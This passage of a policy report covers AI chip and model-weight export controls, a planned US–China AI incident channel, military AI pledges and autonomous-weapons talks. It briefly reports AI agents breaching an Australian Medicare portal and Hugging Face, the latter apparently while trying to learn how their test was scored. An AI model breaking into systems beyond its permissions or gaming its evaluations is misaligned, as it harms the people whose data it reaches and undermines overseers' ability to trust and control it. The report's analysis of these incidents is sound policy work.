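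There is little evidence that the entry reduced the spyware trade. The EU has had intrusion software on its control list since 2015, but Hinck notes continued reports of European companies selling surveillance tools to Middle Eastern dictators. A licensing rule also does not stop a sale that the exporting government wants. Israel is not a Wassenaar member but follows the group's control lists, and its defence ministry approved exports of NSO Group's Pegasus spyware to governments that used it against journalists and activists.

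The rule did give governments some power over their own companies. In 2016 Italy revoked a general export licence held by the spyware company Hacking Team, and in 2023 German prosecutors charged former managers of FinFisher with selling spyware to Turkey without a licence. But there is no reliable public count of spyware sales before and after 2013, and customers could turn to sellers in countries with looser rules.

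### Current rules on AI chips

Since October 2022 the United States has required licences to send the most advanced AI chips to China. The American company Nvidia designs most of these chips and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of them, so governments need to watch only a few companies.

The policy has since loosened for direct sales. In December 2025 President Trump said the United States would allow sales of the H200, a powerful but older Nvidia chip, to approved Chinese customers in return for 25% of the revenue. The offer excluded the newer Blackwell chips. The Commerce Department began considering H200 licences case by case in January 2026. Its export control chief, Jeffrey Kessler, has pressed staff to approve them faster, according to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. But by mid-November Nvidia had stopped selling AI chips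 to China despite having American approval, Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) reports.

At the same time, the United States has tightened the rules on chips outside China. A Chinese company that could not legally buy an advanced chip could still rent time on one in another country, according to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* (2026). On 16 November the Commerce Department issued a rule on overseas data centres, which took effect three days later. The rule restricts sales to third-party data centres in countries under an American arms embargo and requires licences for five more countries, according to Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026).

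Smuggling is a separate problem. House Democrats want records from an investigation into whether Nvidia chips were diverted through Singapore, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026).

### Model weights and the June 2026 order

A model's weights are the numbers it learns during training, and anyone with a copy of them and enough computing power can run the model. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Commerce Department issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required a licence to export the weights of some models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. It exempted models whose developers had published the weights, since anyone could already download those. The rule also limited chip exports to most of the world. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with most of it,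 the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it.

A year later, on 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department sent a letter to one company, Anthropic, requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreigner access to its Mythos and Fable models. The requirement applied anywhere in the world and covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The law firm calls it unprecedented for the government to extend export controls both to AI models and to providing access to them.

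Anthropic disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 the same day. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman (2026) report in *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* that officials worried military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern could misuse advanced models. The government also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, according to DW. Later in June, the government let Anthropic release its models to some trusted partners, and it lifted the controls on the 30th. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that Fable 5 became available again to users worldwide on 1 July.

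The order worked quickly because the models ran as an online service that Anthropic could switch off. The order could not have recalled published or stolen weights. There is no public evidence that the shutdown prevented misuse.

The satellite rules lasted 15 years because Congress had written them into law. Officials could impose and lift the AI order within 18 days, which made it easier to correct but gave users and companies little warning. The government did not publish the order, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). S&P Global (2026) reports that Kessler told Congress other agencies had not formally reviewed the order and were not legally required to.

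### Why chips are easier to control than code

Vermeer (2024) argues in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* that governments usually find physical goods easier to control than information, using encryption as an example. Until the late 1990s, the United States restricted exports of strong encryption. This probably slowed its spread, but people who badly wanted it could still get it. Software makers also built weaker encryption into products for export, and some of the resulting security flaws lasted for decades.

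But a country that can stop its own exports may not be able to stop buyers from finding another supplier. Satellites are large and expensive, and American companies had posted armed guards around theirs before Chinese launches. The United States could block the export of any American satellite, but it could not stop a European company from selling one with no American parts. Chip controls have a better chance of working because the United States and its partners dominate the supply of the most advanced chips, though that advantage could shrink as Chinese manufacturers improve.

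Van Atta and colleagues were pessimistic about chip controls in 2008 because they expected production to keep spreading across Asia. The top of the market has since become concentrated in a few companies, which weakens that argument. They also warned that companies selling general-purpose chipmaking equipment to China might be unable to confirm that nobody would use it for military products, and that warning still applies. Officials who count AI chips face a similar difficulty, because a chip count does not show what a model is for.

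Hacking tools are harder still to control, because sellers can copy them easily and the same tool can protect a network or break into it, depending on the buyer's intentions. Model weights are just as easy to copy, but running them takes far more computing power. While a developer keeps the weights on its own servers, a government can control access through that company. Once the weights are public, export controls can do little except limit access to the chips needed to run them.

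### Whether controls help or hinder agreement

Controls can make a rival less willing to cooperate. According to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026), the United States proposed in September 2026 that it and China alert each other to serious AI incidents, but it kept chip controls, which China has consistently wanted to reopen, out of the talks. Chinese officials could reasonably conclude that the United States wants to preserve its lead more than it wants limits on both sides. Controls also give China a reason to build its own chips. The Pentagon and State Department found with satellites that a country becomes harder to observe when it stops buying American technology.

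The opposing view is that controls give the United States something to trade. In November 2000 China promised not to help other countries develop missiles that could carry nuclear weapons, and the United States said it would resume processing licences to launch American satellites on Chinese rockets. The bargain ended in September 2001, when the United States accused a Chinese company of sending missile technology to Pakistan and imposed sanctions that again blocked satellite exports to China. The episode shows that a government can exchange access to technology for a promise about weapons, though it still has to check whether the other side keeps it.

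Supporters can also argue that slowing China gives governments more time to agree on safety rules, and that a concentrated chip supply would make it easier to monitor a future agreement. But these benefits depend on how the United States uses its leverage. It offered to allow H200 sales to China for a share of the revenue, without asking China to limit its use of AI. In a November 2025 trade truce, the two governments suspended some export controls, including China's on rare earths, but the truce did not restrict weapons or AI either.

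Chip controls were in force when the two presidents agreed on the AI safety channel in September 2026, so they do not rule out every agreement. But a communication channel requires China to give up little. A limit on AI development could lock in the American lead, so China would probably want the United States to relax its chip controls in return.

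## Hotlines, from cyber incidents to AI incidents

The AI channel that the United States and China agreed on in September 2026 is a confidence-building measure. It should let either government tell the other about a dangerous event before the other misreads it. Rival governments have set up similar lines for nuclear weapons, military encounters and computer networks. The equipment has mostly worked, but governments have often left the lines unused when relations were at their worst.

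### The US–Russian cyber measures of 2013

On 17 June 2013, at a summit in Northern Ireland, Presidents Barack Obama and Vladimir Putin announced three ways for their governments to communicate about cyber incidents. The first was for engineers on each country's computer emergency response team to send their counterparts technical details of malware that seemed to come from the other country's territory.

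The second used the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centres, offices in Washington and Moscow that exchange notices under arms control agreements, such as warnings of missile launches. The two governments had agreed to create them in 1987, and staff are on duty around the clock. Officials worried about an intrusion could now send a formal question through the centres. The third was a secure phone line for use in a crisis, between the White House's cybersecurity coordinator and a deputy secretary of Russia's Security Council. It was part of the system that already connected the two countries' leaders.

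These measures followed Cold War models, which *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* (Ruhl, 2024) also recommends for AI. During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, the Soviet embassy in Washington still sent messages by telegram, and Ambassador Anatoly Dobrynin later recalled hoping that the messenger would go straight to the Western Union office. The superpowers set up a direct link the following year. In 1971, each also promised to tell the other immediately about any accident or unexplained incident that might detonate one of its own nuclear weapons. The 2013 measures provided lines for cyber incidents but created no comparable duty to use them.

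After Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, the United States suspended the working group that was supposed to develop the measures. The link through the nuclear centres survived, and the Obama administration used it on 31 October 2016, eight days before the presidential election. Miller, Nakashima and Entous (2017) describe the message in *Obama's secret struggle to punish Russia for Putin's election assault*, an investigation for The Washington Post. The administration told Russia that it had detected malicious activity from Russian servers against American election systems, and that it would regard meddling as unacceptable. Russia confirmed receipt the next day but replied only after the election, with a denial.

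The line delivered the message, but it is hard to tell whether the message changed anything. American officials had feared an attack on voting systems on election day, and none came. But Obama had already warned Putin in person that September, and Russia may never have planned such an attack. WikiLeaks went on publishing emails stolen from Hillary Clinton's campaign chairman until just before the vote.

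The case is also a poor test of whether a hotline can clear up misunderstandings, which was its original purpose. American intelligence agencies had publicly accused Russia more than three weeks earlier, so by late October there was little left to misunderstand. The message was a warning, and sending it through a special channel could not make Russia believe that the United States would act on it.

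The United States has closed a channel too. In 2021 Putin and President Joe Biden began expert talks on ransomware, and in January 2022 Russia arrested members of a criminal group that had attacked American companies. That April, weeks after the invasion of Ukraine, a Russian official said the United States had pulled out of the talks and closed the channel.

### Contact lists in Europe and at the United Nations

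The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) has 57 members, including the United States, Russia and Ukraine but not China. They adopted 11 voluntary cyber measures in December 2013 and five more in March 2016. Under these measures, members name officials whom other members can contact about an incident. Members can also ask for consultations if they fear a misunderstanding. OSCE staff regularly test whether the contacts respond.

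The UN directory, which opened in May 2024, does something similar worldwide. Each country can list a diplomatic contact and a technical one. More than 110 of the UN's 193 members had joined by mid-2025. The UN sends test messages and has run an exercise in which the contacts practised handling an incident.

Most of the public evidence that anyone uses these lists comes from such tests. Russia and Ukraine were both OSCE members when hackers cut off electricity in Ukraine in 2015 and 2016, and again during the Viasat attack in 2022, but there is no well-documented case of the OSCE measures calming a dispute between them. The public record may understate the measures' value, since governments rarely publicise routine calls. A directory probably helps least when the victim thinks the other government ordered the attack, and most when a small country needs to tell a distant one that a server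 there is attacking its hospitals.

### Unanswered calls between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China have had a hotline between their capitals since 1998 and a military one, the Defense Telephone Link, since 2008. In *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, describe how both have failed.

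In May 1999 an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade during NATO's war against Yugoslavia, killing three people. The United States called it a mistake and blamed outdated maps. American calls on the hotline went unanswered, and President Jiang Zemin did not speak to President Bill Clinton until a week after the bombing. In April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane near the island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot died and the American crew made an emergency landing on the island, where China held them for 11 days. American calls again went unanswered.

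Another problem with the military line is that callers have to give 48 hours' notice. China left the line dormant in August 2022, when Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. Nobody formally suspended it, but China cancelled several other military talks in protest, which in Elmgren and Koh's view made the line effectively unusable.

The hotline went unused again in February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States. The US defense secretary asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart that day, but China refused. Its defense ministry later said the shooting had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation.

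At least one case is more encouraging. In 2020 American officials learned that the Chinese military feared a surprise attack before the US election. According to Ruhl, General Mark Milley, the top American officer, reportedly used the military line to promise his Chinese counterpart that none was coming. China had an obvious reason to take the call because it wanted to know whether an attack was coming, and it had no public insult to answer first.

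### Why a working line can fail

American officials tend to see a hotline as a safety measure that both sides should want in a crisis. For China, answering is also a political act. After an embassy bombing or a visit to Taiwan, refusing to talk is one of the easiest ways to show anger, and answering at once could look like accepting what happened.

Chinese officials have also reportedly compared crisis lines to seat belts for a speeding driver. American ships and aircraft operate near China's coast far more often than Chinese ones do near America's, so a crisis line that makes these encounters safer might encourage the United States to continue them. The argument has some force for military patrols but is less persuasive for AI accidents, which could start in either country.

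Another difficulty is that an official who answers during a crisis may know less than the caller and have no permission to say anything until senior leaders agree on a position, which faster equipment will not solve.

Elmgren and Koh propose putting the AI channel in civilian agencies, because military contacts are usually among the first to be cut off in a political dispute. They also want officials to use it routinely for minor matters. This seems sensible, since engineers who exchange messages every month would at least know each other, and a sudden silence would be easier to notice. But the actual channel came out of trade negotiations, so a dispute over tariffs or chips could interrupt it, just as a dispute over Taiwan interrupted the military line.

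### The agreement of September 2026

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng discussed AI on 20 September at JPMorgan Chase's New York offices. The American side proposed that the governments notify each other of AI incidents that threaten national security. China's commerce ministry called the discussion the first dialogue on AI within the two countries' economic and trade talks, according to CCTV News' *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*. The ministry said follow-up work would also stay within those talks.

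The presidents endorsed the idea during Xi Jinping's state visit later that week. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes very similar texts from the two governments, both announcing a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents.

The texts give the technology different names. The White House called the talks the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and said both leaders had agreed to use Trump's preferred term instead of "artificial intelligence". The Chinese government called them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". This probably makes little practical difference, because Trump uses "super intelligence" for AI in general. But many researchers use the term only for systems far more capable than people, so the final rules would have to make clear that the channel also covers ordinary systems.

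The two sides also differed on when the next exchange would happen. The White House said "by" November, and China said "in" November. In its readout of the presidents' meeting, China also went a little further than the American text by affirming that AI must remain under human control, which recalls the two countries' 2024 statement on nuclear decisions.

The presidents also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). This matters for the AI channel because messages about an accident with a military system might go through the defence ministries.

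American officials quickly set limits on the dialogue. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, wrote that it must not "drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). Trump was reluctant to add guardrails that might cost the United States its lead.

### Whether the November exchange took place

According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said on 10 November that the presidents' coming meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. He expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release.

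Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer communication on its security risks, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Bessent said afterwards that the presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Neither account mentions a separate session of the dialogue or progress on the incident channel. On 24 November, an opinion article by Gilad Abiri in Caixin, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), still described the next round as scheduled for November.

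By early December, there was no public confirmation of another meeting in the dialogue. Officials may have met privately, or the governments may count the summit as the exchange. Either way, the governments have not published a procedure for using the channel.

### What the governments have not defined

The most important gap is the threshold for sending an alert. The American proposal referred to threats to national security, but each government could interpret that differently. According to Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology site, the main unresolved dispute is over who has the right to decide what qualifies, with China insisting on equal treatment. China's leaders also judge AI by the danger it poses to Communist Party rule, so they might consider a chatbot that spreads banned political material a serious incident, and the United States would almost certainly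 disagree.

The governments also haven't explained who will staff the channel or what should happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). A recipient might only have to acknowledge the message, or it might have to investigate and reply by a deadline.

Chinese negotiators had apparently expected to deal with such details in November. Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary by a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, says the September talks were short of time. It lists questions for the next round, including which incidents to report, how quickly, and what should happen if a government fails to report one. The last question suggests that some people in China want more than a voluntary phone line.

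A reported near miss from the spring of 2026 shows how hard the threshold would be to apply. According to Huxiu's summary of a CNN investigation, an AI chatbot helped American military analysts produce a report that a Chinese cargo ship was carrying parts for nuclear weapons to Iran. Aircraft took off and special forces prepared to board the ship before a senior analyst realised that the intelligence was baseless. The Pentagon declined to comment.

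If the account is accurate, the mistake could have caused a confrontation between two nuclear powers. But the United States caught it in time and would have had little reason to tell China. A narrow reporting threshold would not have covered the incident, while a broad one would require each government to admit mistakes that the other would otherwise never discover, which neither is likely to do reliably. The channel would have been most useful if the boarding had gone ahead, because the United States could then have explained its error while the crew were still safe.

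### Is this arms control?

Lonergan (2026) argues in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* that the dialogue and the channel should be judged as confidence-building measures, by whether they make accidental escalation less likely. They will not slow AI development in either country or change the balance of power between them, and neither comes with verification or enforcement.

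A hotline between enemies could count as arms control under Schelling and Halperin's broad definition, so the disagreement is partly about words. Lonergan's distinction is still useful for deciding what to expect. The agreement will have failed if an accident happens and nobody calls, or if a call goes unanswered, but not if Chinese companies release more capable models next year.

The distinction also helps explain why the two governments could agree at all. Both want the military advantages of AI and worry about how it could affect a nuclear crisis. In a 2021 position paper that Lonergan quotes, China acknowledged that military AI could worsen miscalculation and escalate conflicts. A communication channel addresses that worry and requires little sacrifice from either government.

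Abiri points out in Caixin that an alert is useful only after something has gone wrong. He wants the two governments to discuss next what developers must do before releasing a powerful system. Those talks would be more ambitious, and closer to arms control if the two countries agreed on limits.

### The case for a standing dialogue

People using a hotline need to have already agreed on what their terms mean. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, another IAPS proposal, Godek and Elmgren recommend a permanent forum to develop shared definitions of AI risks and incidents, exchange information routinely, set notification procedures and review incidents afterwards. A coordinating group would oversee smaller groups of technical officials, cybersecurity specialists and people from industry.

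Their main model is the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998, under which American and Chinese officers meet to discuss safety at sea and in the air. They think it shows that the two countries can keep talking if meetings are regular, the subject is narrow and both see some benefit. The precedent is weaker than this suggests, because China cancelled these talks, along with other meetings, over Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in 2022, and they did not resume until 2024. Still, a forum that stops for two years and then resumes may be better than having to create one during a crisis.

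Elmgren and Koh suggest that the State Department run the American end of the channel with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which already tests models from leading American companies before release. On the Chinese side, the foreign ministry could work with the Cyberspace Administration, the country's main AI regulator. The channel would carry only facts about an incident, and officials would handle accusations and intelligence elsewhere. Participation would be voluntary, unlike in the Chinese commentary's version.

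Keeping accusations out of the channel may be difficult, since the first question after any break-in is who was responsible.

### If an AI agent broke into a Chinese ministry

In June 2026, an AI agent belonging to OpenAI breached an Australian government portal holding data from Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The government did not find out until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

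Australia is a close American ally. Suppose instead that an American company's agent got into a Chinese health ministry's records during testing, and that the new channel was already working.

The company would probably be the first to know what had happened, if it was watching the agent closely. The ministry might be the first to notice an intruder, but it would see only connections from rented American servers and might well suspect an American intelligence agency. The US government could be the last to hear. A hotline would have shortened Australia's three-month wait only if the company had promptly told Washington, or the Australians directly. Elmgren and Koh admit that both countries have poor systems for reporting AI incidents at home, but argue that fixing them first would take too long.

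Once American officials knew about the breach, they would have to decide whether it was serious enough to report. Elmgren and Koh define an AI incident as an event that endangers life or property and requires an urgent, large-scale response. A breach with minor effects would probably not qualify for an emergency alert, although it might fit one of the less urgent levels in their three-tier system. But Chinese officials might already have noticed the intruder and be treating it as espionage. The threshold should therefore probably depend partly on how an event looks to the other government, and entry into a government network should count even if the agent does no damage.

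The first message could be short. It should state which system the agent entered, the times and network addresses involved, and whether the company has stopped the agent. A second message could list the records the agent read or copied and explain how it got in, so that the ministry could close the gap.

The second message is harder to send, because explaining the method might teach China a technique that works on other networks. Full records of the test could also reveal what an unreleased American model can do. The same conflict between detection and disclosure makes states refuse weapons inspections. The company's lawyers might also object, because the message would amount to an admission.

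American officials would also have reason to hesitate if an American intelligence agency had already infiltrated the same ministry, because an honest warning about the AI agent would prompt a search that might expose the agency's spying too.

### Telling an accident from an attack

The Chinese officials who received the message would have to decide whether to believe it. A break-in by a runaway agent can leave the same traces as one that a government ordered, and "the AI did it" would be a convenient excuse for a spy. How much a notice should reassure them depends on how often a guilty government would send the same one. The probability that the breach was an accident, once a notice has arrived, is

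*pa* / [*pa* + (1 − *p*)*f*]

Here *p* is the probability the officials gave to an accident beforehand, *a* is the chance that a government would send a notice after a real accident, and *f* is the chance that it would send a false notice to cover for an espionage operation.

Suppose, for illustration, that the officials start with a 20% chance of an accident and expect a notice after 90% of real ones. If the notice arrives before they have found the intruder, it is probably honest, because a spy has little reason to reveal an operation that nobody has noticed. With *f* at 5%, the probability of an accident rises to 82%. If the notice arrives only after China has complained, a false explanation is much more tempting, and with *f* at 50% the probability is only 31%. An early notice is far more convincing, which is a good reason to report before the investigation is complete.

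Technical evidence could help, since companies often keep records of an agent's instructions, actions and written reasoning. After OpenAI agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, the independent evaluator METR examined such evidence. In August, its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how their test was scored.

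A Chinese investigator would have less reason to trust records from an American company, because the company could alter them or leave some out. The ministry could check them against its own logs. If the company listed every file the agent had opened, including some the ministry had not yet noticed, its account would be more believable. But the check would take time, perhaps weeks, and would show only that the agent's actions matched the company's account. It could not rule out that somebody had told the agent to enter the ministry's systems.

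A few weeks of uncertainty about an intrusion into a health database would be unpleasant but manageable. But if the agent had entered a military command network during a crisis over Taiwan, Chinese leaders might have to act on the first message alone.

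## Political commitments on military and advanced AI

The United States and China have promised to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, and dozens of governments have endorsed broader principles for military AI. These commitments are voluntary, and nobody has the right to check them. Compliance would also be hard to verify, because other countries usually cannot see whether a human controls a weapon. In November 2026, governments meeting in Geneva agreed to draft rules on autonomous weapons but left open whether the rules would be binding. Several AI companies and governments signed a declaration on advanced AI the same month.

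### The main promises on military AI

In February 2023 the United States launched a declaration on the military use of AI, which it revised that November. Under the final text, published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs as *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, armed forces should use AI "within a responsible human chain of command and control". Senior officials should oversee the riskiest systems, and commanders should be able to switch off a system that behaves unexpectedly. Armed forces should test each system for clearly defined uses throughout its life. Endorsing governments promise to publish information on how they carry out the declaration, but each decides how much. Vergun's *U.S. Endorses Responsible AI Measures for Global Militaries* reported that 47 states had endorsed it by November 2023. By late 2024 the number had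 reached 58, not including China or Russia.

The February version also included a commitment to human control of all actions "critical to informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. The November version left this out. On 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed at a meeting in Peru that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement is narrower than the February commitment because it does not mention the information behind the decision. A country could comply with it and still use AI to judge whether radar signals showed incoming missiles.

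In 2023, the Netherlands and South Korea started REAIM, a series of summits on responsible military AI. Each summit has produced a voluntary text.

| Commitment | Content | Support | Means of checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political Declaration, 2023 | Human responsibility, testing, training and the ability to switch systems off | 58 states by late 2024, including the United States | None; governments report what they choose |
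| REAIM, The Hague, February 2023 | General call for responsible use | More than 50 states, including the United States and China | None |
| REAIM, Seoul, September 2024 | More detailed "blueprint for action" | About 60 states, including the United States but not China | None |
| US–China statement, November 2024 | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | The United States and China | None |
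| REAIM, A Coruña, February 2026 | 20 principles, including human responsibility and robust testing | 45 states, but not the United States or China | None; governments share information where security allows |

RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026) reports more than 50 endorsements at The Hague, while South China Morning Post's *US, China, other nations urge ‘responsible’ use of military artificial intelligence* reports more than 60.

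### Who declined the 2026 summit text

Only 35 of the 85 countries at the A Coruña summit endorsed its text on the day, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*. *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), from Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, now lists 45 countries, including the nuclear-armed states Britain, France and Pakistan, but not the United States or China.

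Waldersee (2026), in *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*, reported that delegates said uncertainty about relations between the United States and Europe had made some countries hesitant to sign joint agreements. The Spanish list fits this explanation because it omits Poland and the three Baltic states, which depend heavily on American protection against Russia, although their absence does not prove that this was the reason. Some governments were also uneasy about endorsing more concrete policies, even in a non-binding text. RSIS adds that the summit had been delayed from 2025 to 2026 and lost momentum, and that it took place during a dispute over a possible American annexation of Greenland.

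These accounts explain the general fall in support better than they explain the decisions of the United States and China. China had already declined to endorse the 2024 text, and at the first summit it had recommended working through the United Nations. The United States had endorsed both earlier texts under Biden, so the change of administration is an obvious explanation for its absence.

An expert commission set up through the REAIM process had recommended a binding agreement to keep humans in control of nuclear use, but the summit left this out of its text. In 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on the risks of combining AI with nuclear weapons, and every nuclear-armed state voted against it or abstained. By voting this way, the United States and China did not withdraw the promise they had made a year earlier, because the resolution covered more than the launch decision.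 But the vote suggests that nuclear powers are more willing to describe their own policy than to let other countries help set it.

### The Geneva decision on autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon can choose and attack a target without further human action. Governments have discussed these weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on weapons such as blinding lasers. The treaty's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision.

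In 2023 the parties asked a group of government experts to write "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). By September 2026, more than 70 states considered the group's work a good enough basis for negotiations.

The experts adopted their report by consensus that month. They described a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and other components that can identify, select and engage a target, with loss of life, without an operator's intervention. Aurel Sari points out in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) that earlier drafts required these components to be functionally integrated. A weather station that sends data to a missile battery would not have counted as part of the weapon, because the battery can fire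 without it. The final text requires only that the components operate together. In a network where any of several sensors might find the target, the parts that make up the weapon could change from one attack to the next, so even inspectors with full access might struggle to decide what to inspect.

As a next step, seven supporters of a treaty (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027 on a new protocol, according to Løvold's *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (2026). About 100 countries wanted binding rules by the time the parties met on 16 November, according to The News International's *'Killer robots'* (2026).

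Russia objected to the agenda on the first day, and the talks had to continue informally. The United States then proposed five more years of discussion on optional guidelines. *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites two EU diplomats who said Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel also resisted binding rules. France wanted a document with both binding and non-binding parts.

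Supporters of a treaty gave up most of their text during the last night. Løvold (2026) describes the night in detail in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, though he works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty. At about 2 a.m. on 21 November, delegates were considering a proposal to "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". The proposal no longer specified that the instrument would be binding, but Russia reportedly still objected to both quoted phrases. By 3:30 a.m., delegates had changed "negotiate" to "elaborate" and removed "prohibitions and restrictions". The experts are now due to report in 2028 on an instrument whose legal status is undecided.

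The meeting's Swiss chair, Julien Thoeni, called the agreement a significant achievement, while campaigners called it empty. It commits governments to drafting something, which they had not agreed to do before. But the campaigners have a good case that the drafting has no clear goal. Restoring the word "negotiate" would not have solved this, since Russia could still have vetoed the result.

Some observers therefore want to negotiate elsewhere. Supporters of a ban on landmines did this and produced a binding treaty in 1997, but the United States, Russia and China never joined. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the Baltic states began to withdraw from it because they feared a Russian attack. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons might influence countries outside it, but it would not bind some of the countries most likely to build such weapons. Waiting is also risky. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks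 on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that, according to activists, armed drones have already struck targets independently in a few conflicts, though not on a large scale.

### The Paris Calls of 2018 and 2026

Companies cannot join the Geneva convention, but they have signed two declarations in Paris alongside governments. President Emmanuel Macron launched the first, on cyberspace, in November 2018. Its nine principles include protecting elections from hackers, preventing the spread of malicious software and stopping private companies from hacking back at their attackers. More than 50 states signed at the start, along with Microsoft, Google and many other companies. The United States joined in 2021, but Russia and China never did.

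The first Paris Call probably changed discussion more than behaviour. Its supporters formed working groups, and France and Britain later started separate talks on the trade in commercial hacking tools, which the Call had covered. But there is no well-documented case of a government calling off a cyber operation because of it. There was also no body to decide whether a signatory's conduct was consistent with the Call's principles, including the one on malicious software. Hungary signed in 2018, and a ruling-party politician later admitted that its government had bought the Pegasus spyware. Hungary said its surveillance was lawful, and no body could rule on whether the purchase was consistent with that principle.

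Macron hosted the second Paris Call, on advanced AI, on 9 November 2026. The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026) lists nine states and nine companies, including Britain, Japan, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports six states and ten companies. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussion.

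Developers promised to build ways to shut down models under their control, including during training. They also promised to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", which leaves them a lot of room to refuse. All signatories agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of evaluations in a standard format and to create a shared public collection of material such as testing tools. Governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers. The declaration sets no deadlines or common limits on risk.

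The second declaration has far fewer signatories than the first, but its promises are better suited to companies. OpenAI and Anthropic made promises in 2026 about models they run themselves, whereas Microsoft in 2018 could promise to make its products safer but could not stop governments from hacking. In a year, outsiders will easily be able to check whether the public collection exists and whether companies publish results that readers can compare. The shutdown mechanisms will be harder to judge, because a company could have one that has never worked under realistic conditions.

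The experience of 2018 suggests that adding signatories would not make up for missing results. The signatories would do better to set a deadline for publishing the first evaluations and then publicly name those that miss it.

### Why other countries cannot see human control

A drone that attacks on a human's order can look exactly like one that chooses its own target. The difference may be a software setting that its owner can change between flights, so inspecting the drone would show little about how it will work on its next flight.

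Watching a weapon in battle would not always show whether a person chose its target. Some drones in Ukraine, for example, can keep flying towards a tank after jamming cuts their radio link. The drone is then acting without an operator, but a person may have chosen the tank a few seconds earlier. An observer would need to know what the operator saw and did before the link failed, and only the drone's owner has those records.

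Human approval can also become a formality. In April 2024, +972 Magazine reported that Israeli officers using an AI system called Lavender had sometimes spent about 20 seconds on each person the system identified as a target in Gaza. The Israeli military disputed this account and said analysts had to examine targets independently. If the report is right, the officers could have kept a promise that a human would approve every attack, but the promise would have meant very little. The public heard about the practice from insiders, and outside monitoring could not have shown how long an officer spent on each target.

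Breaking a promise to keep humans in control is therefore much easier to hide than breaking the pledge not to test destructive anti-satellite missiles, where debris would reveal the violation. Honest promises are also weaker, because a government that keeps humans in control has no simple way to prove it.

### Rules modelled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea accord

One way around the problem is to make rules about how autonomous systems behave. In *AI and International Stability* (2021), a report for the American think tank CNAS, Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre propose an international agreement on incidents involving such systems. They point out that other countries can see what a drone does even if they cannot inspect its code.

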